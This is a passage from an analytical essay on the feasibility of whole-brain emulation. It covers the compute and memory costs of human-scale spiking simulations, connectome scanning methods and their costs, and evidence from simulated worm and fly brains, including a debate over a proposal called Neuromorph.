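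The newest human-scale run, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is larger, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on LineShine, a Chinese machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The neurons are again leaky integrate-and-fire, but signals now arrive after realistic delays. The synapses are fixed because Feng and colleagues thought biologists did not yet know enough to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

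As a demonstration, the researchers compared the firing of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of the model. The neurons fired steadily in the normal version and in irregular clusters in the epileptic one. The researchers acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match functional MRI signals.

Europe has no comparable run so far. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) project in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that their software could handle a network about the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on JUPITER, the new German exascale machine. Their largest actual run had 230 million randomly wired neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They also ran a more realistic model of a macaque's visual cortex, which took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of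 activity.

The table compares the main runs. The two on the K computer, an older Japanese machine, come from a survey by Lu and colleagues.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neurons, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,481 |
| Simple neurons wired by distance, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 |
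| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute | almost 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not given |

### Why the processors spend their time waiting

When a simulated neuron fires, the computer has to fetch its list of synapses from memory and do a few operations on each. The target neurons are spread across the machine, so it also has to send messages to other chips. The arithmetic is trivial compared with the fetching and sending.

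Feng and colleagues ran a brain simulation as about 295,000 separate processes, each of which had to send pulses to 19,000 others on average. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sending them one at a time would have used about 4 per cent of the available capacity. The team bundled messages heading in the same direction and sent the less urgent ones early, while the processors were busy with other work. The whole simulation ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than it did with standard communication software.

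Even with these improvements, the program sustained 24.44 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), about 1 per cent of its processors' theoretical maximum. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s on Fugaku, less than 2 per cent of the machine's headline speed.

Percentages this low are normal for work that depends on scattered data. Supercomputer rankings normally use a test of dense arithmetic, on which LineShine scores 2,198 petaflop/s. A second test, HPCG, solves a large set of equations in which most of the entries are zero, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22 petaflop/s and El Capitan, the previous record holder, at 17.41. Both scores are about 1 per cent of what the same machines achieve on the dense test. The HPCG figure, or something close to it, is therefore the better starting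 point for estimating how long a brain simulation would take.

The imbalance between processing speed and memory has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004. Processing speed rose from 41 teraflop/s to 1.74 exaflop/s, a factor of about 42,400, while memory rose from 10 terabytes to 5.4 petabytes, a factor of only 540. El Capitan therefore has nearly 80 times less memory per unit of processing speed. Data transfer rates have also lagged. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

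Human-scale simulations have fit into available memory partly by not storing their synapses in full. The GPUs that Lu and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which works out to less than five bytes for every synapse in the model. Golosio and colleagues note that this model does not store information about individual synapses. CerebroSim can go further by recreating synapses when they are needed. Feeding the same seed into a random number generator produces the same target, strength and delay each time. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original.

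Neuromorph could not use this trick for long, because no random seed can recreate the changes that learning makes to a synapse. The computer has to store every strength that has changed. The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation estimates that a synapse with long-term plasticity needs about 32 bytes, which comes to 5.4 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. The part of LineShine that ran CerebroSim has 10.6 petabytes of memory, so the synapses would fit. But only 1.2 petabytes of that is fast memory, where Feng and colleagues put their synapses to speed up the run. A model that learned would have to keep most of its synapses in slower memory or spread them over several times as many processors.

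### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, such as SpiNNaker, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, are designed to avoid the problem by putting memory next to many small processors, which work only when pulses arrive. IBM also simulated a TrueNorth network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, using an ordinary supercomputer instead of the chips themselves. The simulation ran 388 times slower than real time.

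Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run them 20 times faster than real time. That is much faster than any of the large supercomputer runs, but Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 2,000 in the brain. A human brain's synapses would fill more than 1,300 Hala Points. Pulses would then have to travel between machines, which would bring back the communication problem that the design avoids within a chip. Lu and colleagues also mention the brain's uneven long-range connections and a shortage of hardware as obstacles to human-scale models on neuromorphic systems.

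### The time and cost of one brain-year

At the speeds Lu and colleagues achieved, simulating one year of brain activity would take 65 years at the lowest firing rate and about 119 at the highest. The 65-year run would use about 910,000 GPU-years, and the simulated brain would learn nothing during it because its synapses can't change.

The 2026 memo estimates what newer chips could do with a better model. It assumes five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, event-driven synapses and long-term plasticity. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. For the arithmetic alone, about 5,000 of these would be enough to run a brain in real time. Storing the synapses takes more:

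- 40,000 chips if the model keeps every synapse
- 20,000, the central estimate, if it drops a moderate share of the weakest ones
- 10,000 if it drops most of them.

Nobody has tested how many synapses a detailed brain model can lose and still work, but the memo's memory estimate of 3 to 5 petabytes looks reasonable. The largest run by Golosio and colleagues had 65.5 terabytes of GPU memory for 2.59 trillion synapses, or at most 25 bytes each. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would need up to 4.3 petabytes.

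The memo uses a 2026 cloud price of $2 per chip-hour. Then

20,000 chips × 8,766 hours × $2 ≈ $350 million per brain-year.

The cost falls to $175 million with 10,000 chips and rises to $700 million with 40,000. At the central estimate, each 50-cent change in the hourly price moves the total by about $88 million.

These figures assume real-time speed, which no human-scale run has come close to. A rough check is to compare how many pulses each chip must deliver to synapses. In the runs by Lu and colleagues, each GPU delivered between 370 million and 860 million per second. In the memo's version without pruning, each of the 40,000 chips would have to deliver more than four billion per second, or 5 to 12 times as many, even if neurons fired only once a second. An H100 is a much better chip than the ones Lu and colleagues had, so this may be achievable, but it would need software that nobody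 has demonstrated at this scale. If the simulation ran ten times slower than planned, a brain-year would take ten years and cost $3.5 billion.

The memo uses a forecast, based on chip production capacity, that the world's stock of AI chips will reach 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. The 2026 stock could run 2,000 brains at once if it were used for nothing else, or 20 if 1 per cent of it were used for brain simulation. Each generation in Kokotajlo's search has 100,000 brains. Running a whole generation at once in real time would take two billion chips, 50 times the forecast stock for 2026, and cost $35 trillion.

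*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics (2026)*, a review of brain models, describes large simulations that model individual neurons as "poorly suited to repeated parameter sweeps", and Neuromorph consists almost entirely of such sweeps.

### How fast a simulated brain could run

Running the brain faster than real time would make each simulated year cheaper, since the same chips would finish sooner, but the memo puts the limit at about five times real time. In its calculation, each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, so a real-time simulation has 100 microseconds to compute it. With 20,000 chips, each chip has about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes around 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering pulses. At ten times real time, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even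 to update the neurons. At the fivefold limit, a brain-year would take 73 days and cost about $70 million.

This limit rests on the memo's assumption that all the chips must exchange pulses before any of them can start the next step. But signals in a brain take time to arrive. In CerebroSim the average delay is about 76 steps, and Feng and colleagues use that time to send messages in the background. If software could hide all the communication this way, the arithmetic would allow a speed of about nine times real time. Simpler neurons would allow higher speeds, because a leaky integrate-and-fire cell needs at least 80 times less arithmetic than the memo's five-compartment neuron. Adding chips would also shorten each step, at a higher price per hour.

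At much higher speeds, the network becomes the main limit. A message between neighbouring points in LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds. If chips had to exchange pulses at every step, that delay alone would keep a simulation below 100 times real time, however simple its neurons were. Kokotajlo's five-year search would need brains running at about 20,000 times real time, which leaves 5 nanoseconds for each step. Light travels only 1.5 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a room full of computers within one step.

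## What a brain scan records and what it leaves blank

Neuromorph's simulated brain begins as a scan. MRI works on living people, but each of its measurements averages over a great many neurons. To see single synapses, researchers have to cut up a dead brain or dissolve part of it. This kind of scan records the wiring well, but it records much less of the chemistry that determines what the wiring does. It also captures only one moment, so it can't show how the brain was changing.

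### From tissue to wiring diagram

Every method begins with fixation, in which chemicals lock the brain's structures in place before they decay. For electron microscopy, technicians then cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each one with a beam of electrons. The images need a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres, or the thinnest fibres blur into each other. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from section to section. It sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, so people have to correct its work, which is called proofreading.

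The 2026 map of a male fruit fly's nervous system shows how much work such mapping takes. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the researchers cut a specimen the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a thin layer and scanned again. This took a year with seven electron microscopes. The cuts left small gaps between the pieces. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, a generative AI model filled the gaps with tissue that looked continuous, and a second model then traced the neurons. Even a finished connectome therefore contains some plausible guesses, though far fewer than Neuromorph would need.

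Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper, but they can't separate points less than about 300 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets round this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers anchor the molecules they want to see to a gel, break down whatever holds the tissue rigid, and add water. The gel swells four to five times in every direction and carries the molecules with it, which improves the effective resolution to about 70 nanometres, according to the review *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*. LICONN, introduced in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, expands the tissue more than once, to about 16 times its original width. This improves the resolution to roughly 20 nanometres, enough to trace neurons and see single synapses. The method was tested on about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

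Electron microscopy shows shapes in fine detail but reveals little chemistry, because different receptor proteins look alike. In expanded tissue, researchers can add glowing antibodies that stick to chosen proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues mention protocols that locate about 20 proteins this way, which is few compared with the some 200 kinds of molecule that help change the strength of synapses.

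Antibodies also make protein barcodes possible. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives neurons different combinations of marker proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours. If software loses track of a fibre at a damaged spot, it can look for the same colour on the other side. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, would give about a million combinations. A mouse has many more neurons than that, but a neuron's barcode only has to differ from those of nearby neurons. The neurons must make the marker proteins themselves, so the brain needs genetic treatment while still alive, which would be a serious obstacle with a human donor.

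### Flies are finished, mice are not

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly updated to 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about ten whole nervous systems |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brains imaged and traced, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
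| Adult fruit fly | 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain |

The mouse and human samples are also less finished than the fly maps. In the human sample, people had fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

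The male fly's map is the largest so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, and work on fish and mice continues. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 420 times as many neurons as the fly's. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) describes a five-year US National Science Foundation project that includes a shared imaging centre, where researchers will be able to study mouse neurons and other tissues. The Janelia Research Campus, which helped to map the fly, next plans to map *Danionella*, a transparent fish with only about three times as many neurons as a fly, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

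Another group has started mapping mouse neurons without tracing them. In Connectome-seq, each neuron carries its own RNA barcode to its synapses. Researchers isolate the synapses and sequence the pairs of barcodes there to learn which neurons were connected. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons and hope to map the whole brain, according to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*.

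### What a scan costs

The first worm connectome, traced by hand, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

The mouse figure is in line with a 2023 estimate that Schons cites from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The trust estimated that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, imaging would cost only $200 million to $300 million, and the whole job would take up to 17 years. Schons now believes $100 million and about five years could be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool from Google.

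At the forecast $100 million, a mouse brain would cost about $1.40 per neuron, roughly 70 times less per neuron than in the fish. With PATHFINDER, proofreading covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, so a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours. If those are hours of human work, wages of $15 an hour would use up all of the $100 million. The forecast therefore seems to depend on barcodes or better software removing most of the proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe E11 Bio's approach as unproven at scale.

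The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes at current speeds would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. LICONN, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, would need about 900,000 microscope-years. Another type of light microscope already collects data 56 times faster than LICONN, but its resolution is too low. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's way of preparing tissue, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, and the microscopes would cost roughly $4 billion.

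*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* allows a rough check of the memo's figure. It describes an experiment in which researchers expanded a mouse olfactory bulb to twice its width and imaged it in ten days. They could follow axons, the neurons' output fibres, but could not reconstruct some of the input branches and synapses. The paper assumes that 4.5-fold expansion would solve this. With that expansion and the same imaging speed, a human brain would take about 12,000 microscope-years, which is close to the memo's figure. But LICONN's developers used 16-fold expansion, so 4.5-fold may be too little.

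Recording more of the brain's chemistry would take more microscope time, because a microscope can distinguish about four to six stained proteins in one pass. Recording 20 proteins would take four or five passes and up to 80,000 microscope-years. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a human brain would contain about 10^21 volume elements, or at least a zettabyte of data before compression. The finished model would need only a few petabytes, hundreds of thousands of times less.

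Neuromorph could avoid most of this expense, since it only needs a plausible template. The Blue Brain Project, which also had no connectome, placed copies of known neuron shapes in a block of virtual cortex, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the density matched measurements. A Neuromorph team could do the same with a few small samples of human tissue. The resulting wiring would have realistic statistics but would not match that of any actual brain.

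### What is missing from the map

Even a perfect connectome lacks most of the numbers that a simulation needs.

| Property | What it affects | What a scan provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ion channel types and densities | When a neuron fires, and in what pattern | Almost nothing from electron microscopy; selected proteins from expansion |
| Receptor types | How a synapse responds to the chemical it receives | The same |
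| Synaptic strength | How hard one neuron pushes another | An estimate from the synapse's size |
| Release probability | How often an arriving pulse releases any chemical | A rough estimate from size |
| Short-term plasticity | Whether rapid pulses have growing or shrinking effects | Very little |
| Chemical modulation | How whole groups of neurons change their responses | At best, the locations of some receptors |
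| Learning rules | How experience changes all of the above | Nothing direct |

*Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) points out that release probability is an important part of synaptic strength but is difficult to measure directly at single synapses. Modulation is even harder to measure, because a brain uses hundreds of modulating signals and a scan can't show when the brain releases them.

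The missing learning rules are the most serious problem for Neuromorph, which depends on a year of learning. To work out a learning rule, an experimenter needs to see the same synapse before and after some event. A scan at this resolution destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse twice.

### Estimating strength from size

Synaptic strength is the missing property that can best be estimated from the scan itself. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) found that the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex increased linearly with synapse size. They put electrodes into two connected neurons, made one fire and recorded the voltage change in the other. Then they found every synapse between the two cells under an electron microscope and measured its size.

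*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), the thesis behind the paper, reports a correlation of 0.73 between synapse size and strength across ten pairs of neurons. Size therefore accounts for about half of the variation in strength, and estimating strength from size should give errors about a third smaller than ignoring size. Larger synapses also had a higher release probability, with a correlation of 0.62.

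The sample was only ten pairs, and their connections were stronger on average than the others Schuhknecht recorded. All ten linked excitatory neurons, which push their targets towards firing. In the one connection onto an inhibitory neuron that he could compare, the response was well above the line. A modeller may need to convert size to strength differently for each type of cell.

The thesis also provides evidence about the shortcut of assuming that neurons connect wherever their branches come close. Under a light microscope, the ten connected pairs appeared to touch at an average of four places per pair. Electron microscopy confirmed only 16 synapses in total, so most of the apparent contacts weren't synapses.

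Even a good estimate of a synapse's strength is not enough to predict its short-term behaviour. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* reports no significant correlation between a connection's average strength and its response to a second pulse. The strongest connections all weakened on the second pulse, but among the rest some weakened and others grew stronger. In flies, modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection between two neurons by counting its synapses, but *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* warns that connections with equal counts can differ in strength.

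### Could a better scan keep the memories?

Neuromorph's builders would guess the details that a scan leaves out, and they expect to lose the scanned person's memories. Whether a better scan could save those memories depends on where the brain stores them. Patients can keep long-term memories after surgery in which doctors cool the brain until its electrical activity stops, so the memories probably don't depend on continuous activity. Synapses are the leading candidate, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) conclude in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that definite proof is still lacking.

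Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths. Fewer (45.6 per cent) thought it possible in principle to read a memory from a static snapshot of the brain, even one that recorded individual molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

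The survey also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemical fixation followed by cold storage. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that it would still contain enough information to decode at least some memories, though answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour, the median was 40 per cent, or 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand. The largest such recordings in mice cover only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons.

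These opinions come from the 12.1 per cent of invited memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of other invited neuroscientists who responded. The specialists were more doubtful about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30 per cent against the others' 50, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and positions of at least some individual molecules, which electron microscopy doesn't provide.

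In simple model networks, wiring can be enough. Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, studied networks of N neurons that store a pattern of activity in their connections. Each neuron i has a value xᵢ of +1 or −1 in the pattern, and the connection between neurons i and j has the strength

Jᵢⱼ = max(0, xᵢxⱼ/√N − τ + noise)

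where τ is a threshold that removes weak connections. The pattern changes each connection by far less than the noise does, so no single synapse reveals it. But the traces add up over many synapses. Let m be the accuracy of the reconstruction, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect copy. Each round of the reconstruction algorithm changes it to

m′ = average of tanh(m/Δ + z√(m/Δ))

where Δ is the effective noise level and z is a random number from a standard bell curve. When m is small, the right-hand side is close to m/Δ. A faint initial guess therefore improves if Δ is below 1 and fades away if it is above 1.

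Goldt and colleagues assumed that the learning rule and the noise level were known, but they are not known for a real brain. An emulation could skip this decoding step, because it would recall a memory by running the network. Both approaches can tolerate some error in the measured synaptic strengths, but neither can recover a pattern from strengths drawn at random. If memories are stored in synapses, Neuromorph would lose them because its builders guessed too much of the wiring, but a sufficiently detailed scan could in principle preserve them.

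## Worms and flies: what happens when a small mapped brain is simulated

The builders of a human Neuromorph would have to guess most of its wiring, but they could copy the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, from a finished map. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the worm to object to the proposal in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. He argued that if a search can fill in the missing details of a human brain, it should be able to do the same for a worm with very little computing, and he asked why nobody had produced a simulated worm that worked.

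Shah's search would run 100 generations of 100 worms, each for one simulated day. At Kokotajlo's rate of 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per neuron per second, it needs

302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP × 10,000 worms ≈ 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP

Shah put the price at about $3 in 2021.

The calculation is correct, although like Kokotajlo's it leaves out synapses. A worm has about 7,000 of them, only 23 per neuron, so updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would raise the price to no more than about $8. Shah's search also has only a millionth as many trials as Kokotajlo's. But even ten billion worm-days would take only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as GPT-3's training, and would cost around $3 million at the same price, so a lack of computing power can't be the reason nobody had done it.

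### Are worms harder per neuron?

Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate, neuron for neuron, because they are so small. Every worm has the same neurons in the same places, so its genes may carry separate instructions for each cell. Genome sizes support this. A worm's genome has about 100 million letters, each worth two bits, or about 660,000 bits per neuron. The human genome has 3.1 billion letters for 86 billion neurons, or less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. Human genes therefore have room only for general rules, and Neuromorph's builders may need to find only those rules.

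Shah answered that if worms were 100 times harder, the search would still cost only $300. Kokotajlo agreed and guessed that the factor was probably no more than 1,000, which would bring the cost to $3,000. Shah also suggested that the genetic argument might support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the worm's genes mainly fix the number and layout of its neurons, which a modeller can copy from the map, while human genes encode expectations about the world that nobody knows how to write down. Shah didn't claim that this was true, only that speculation alone shouldn't settle the matter.

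Shah's main doubt was more general: the proposal leaves many choices open, including which neurons receive the input, which hormones to simulate, and whether to start from a baby's brain or an adult's. Arbitrary choices might never produce anything but gibberish, and searching through all the options would soon use up the budget. Shah expected the worst problems to appear only when somebody tried to build it. Kokotajlo was more hopeful, because he had heard that neural networks "want to work".

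Flies give Kokotajlo's genetic argument some support. Biologists sort the worm's 302 neurons into 118 types, or fewer than three per type. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), a preprint on the male fruit fly, sorts 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 per type. In a human brain the average is probably in the millions. But the argument also makes the worm a poor guide to Neuromorph's prospects, because a simulated worm that crawled would be weak evidence that a simulated human brain could learn. The less the genes specify about each neuron, the more a brain has to learn, so a simulated human brain needs working rules for plasticity that a simulated worm can largely do without.

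### Simulated worms that crawl

Kokotajlo also wondered whether anyone had tried a massive search on worms, since biologists want to understand the animal and have little use for a model that works without explaining it. Shah pointed to at least one similar attempt, in which Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake used a genetic algorithm in 2005. This method keeps the best-scoring sets of numbers, mixes and mutates them, and tests the results again.

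Researchers modelled the circuit that makes a worm move away from a touch. The body was a chain of rigid links, and an oscillator in the model supplied the rhythm of crawling. The map of the worm's nervous system doesn't give the strengths of the connections, so an algorithm searched for strengths that produced the right movement in response to each touch. The virtual worm moved in a wormlike way. Because the researchers had chosen the strengths to get that behaviour, the result shows that the circuit can produce it, but is little evidence of whether the wiring makes it happen.

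BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, is far more detailed. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments with their own ion channels, and a soft body with 96 muscles in a three-dimensional fluid. The simulated worm crawls in a zigzag towards a source of food, as real worms do. Zhao and colleagues fitted three parts of the model:

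- the ion channels, using electrical recordings from a few neurons
- the strengths of the connections, so that pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in living worms
- the conversion of motor neuron activity into muscle contractions.

Fitting a simulation to recordings is better than fitting it to behaviour, because the behaviour can then be used to test the simulation. The third part weakens that test, since a well-chosen conversion can produce some of the behaviour that should come from the neurons.

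Whether these models answer Shah depends on the test. Together, the two models come close to meeting the low bar Kokotajlo had suggested, a worm that wriggles along, avoids damage and approaches food. Neither attempts any part of a much harder test, proposed in a blog post that Shah had cited. In that test, experimenters would train two groups of live worms to respond to the same signal in opposite ways, scan them, and check that the simulated worms kept the difference and could learn something new.

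Progress has been slow partly because the worm's map shows where the synapses are but not which of them excite the receiving cell and which inhibit it. A reviewer for the journal eLife made this point about the worm data when reviewing *The digital sphinx* (2026), a paper from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, and called earlier attempts to model the worm's behaviour "largely unsatisfying". Worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. When researchers stimulated single worm neurons and watched the activity spread, they found that the wiring alone predicted it poorly.

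### A fly brain with one free parameter

Modellers know more about the signs of a fruit fly's connections than a worm's, because software can predict from electron microscope images which chemical a fly neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its targets. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used these predictions and the map of an adult female's brain to build a model of about 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

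When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i changes by

w = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses from j to i

with a plus sign if j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. The input then fades over a few milliseconds. Every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delay, all of which come from earlier fly research. The 0.275 is the only free parameter, meaning the only number that the modellers had to choose for themselves. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses have to receive pulses at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The whole brain stays silent until the modellers activate some of its neurons.

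Shiu and colleagues concentrated on feeding, partly because the complete circuit, from taste to motor neuron, lies within the mapped tissue. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In all 100 runs of the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron called MN9 fire. In a real fly, MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones, MN9 fired in one run out of 100. This is the best evidence in the paper that the fly's own wiring produces the response.

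They then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

| Prediction | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten will make MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing five that flies need for feeding on sugar will clearly weaken MN9's response | 3 of 5 |
| Activating each of 106 cell types will or won't move the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
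| Silencing each of 11 cell types will or won't reduce the response to water | 9 of 11 |

Across 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, including others on taste and on grooming, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. But 106 of these came from one screen in which most cell types did not move the proboscis, and accuracy on the rest was 84 per cent. In the screen, the model predicted that 11 cell types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. It was therefore correct for 95 per cent of the screen, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in a version of a later company announcement on the website Human Progress. A model that predicted no movement every time would have scored 87 per cent, so it is more informative that this one identified 10 of the 14 cell types that did move the proboscis.

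Some of the correct predictions were new discoveries. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding on weak sugar but couldn't fully suppress it when the sugar was strong, and live flies behaved the same way. The model also made a correct prediction about a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch neurons have similar numbers of synapses onto the same cell, 103 and 78, but the model predicted that only the first would strongly activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Counting only the direct connections would have given the wrong answer. In the model, the second group has a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the target cell.

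The model's mistakes came from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model missed this because all its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea. A further experiment suggested that Usnea depends on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model doesn't include.

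The 91 per cent therefore measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions about which neurons take part in a few immediate responses to taste and touch. Shiu and colleagues thought the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be right. They did not test most of what a fly does, so the figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

Even so, the result is fairly encouraging for Neuromorph, because an accurate map produced useful behaviour with only a crude neuron model, identical in every cell. The shuffled runs kept realistic statistics and still failed, which is less encouraging. A Neuromorph team that drew its connection strengths at random would start with something more like the shuffled fly than the real one.

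### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, describing the work as joining existing models of the fly's brain, vision and body.

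The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching taste or touch neurons in the brain model. Software then converts the activity of a few output neurons into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go faster", and separate controllers work out how to move the joints. The body's new position changes what the fly senses next.

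| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | The leg movements |
| Steering | Signals from two types of turning neuron | The leg movements, and how sharply a given signal turns the body |
| Cleaning the antennae | The response to dust | The foreleg movements |
| Feeding | The response to sugar | The conversion of MN9's activity into movement |

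The walking controllers had learned to move by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body, which the company admits is somewhat arbitrary. The engineers use only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

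The brain model receives visual signals from a separate network that other researchers had trained on a visual task. Eon calls these signals "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does. An approaching dark object activates the brain model's escape neurons, but the engineers had not connected them to an escape movement.

Srinivas Turaga, a research group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might make a walking fly if someone attached it to the body in this way. The Transmitter reports that Eon connected the pieces using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation training for the controllers and links set by hand.

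On either version, Turaga seems right about the walking, since the controller would move the legs convincingly whatever the brain was doing. Feeding, however, depends on sugar-sensing neurons activating MN9, which almost never happened when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections. The brain model probably does control when the virtual fly eats and grooms, but the company hasn't published the obvious test, a comparison with a randomly wired brain in the same body. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" as a better name.

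### A worm brain that walks on six legs

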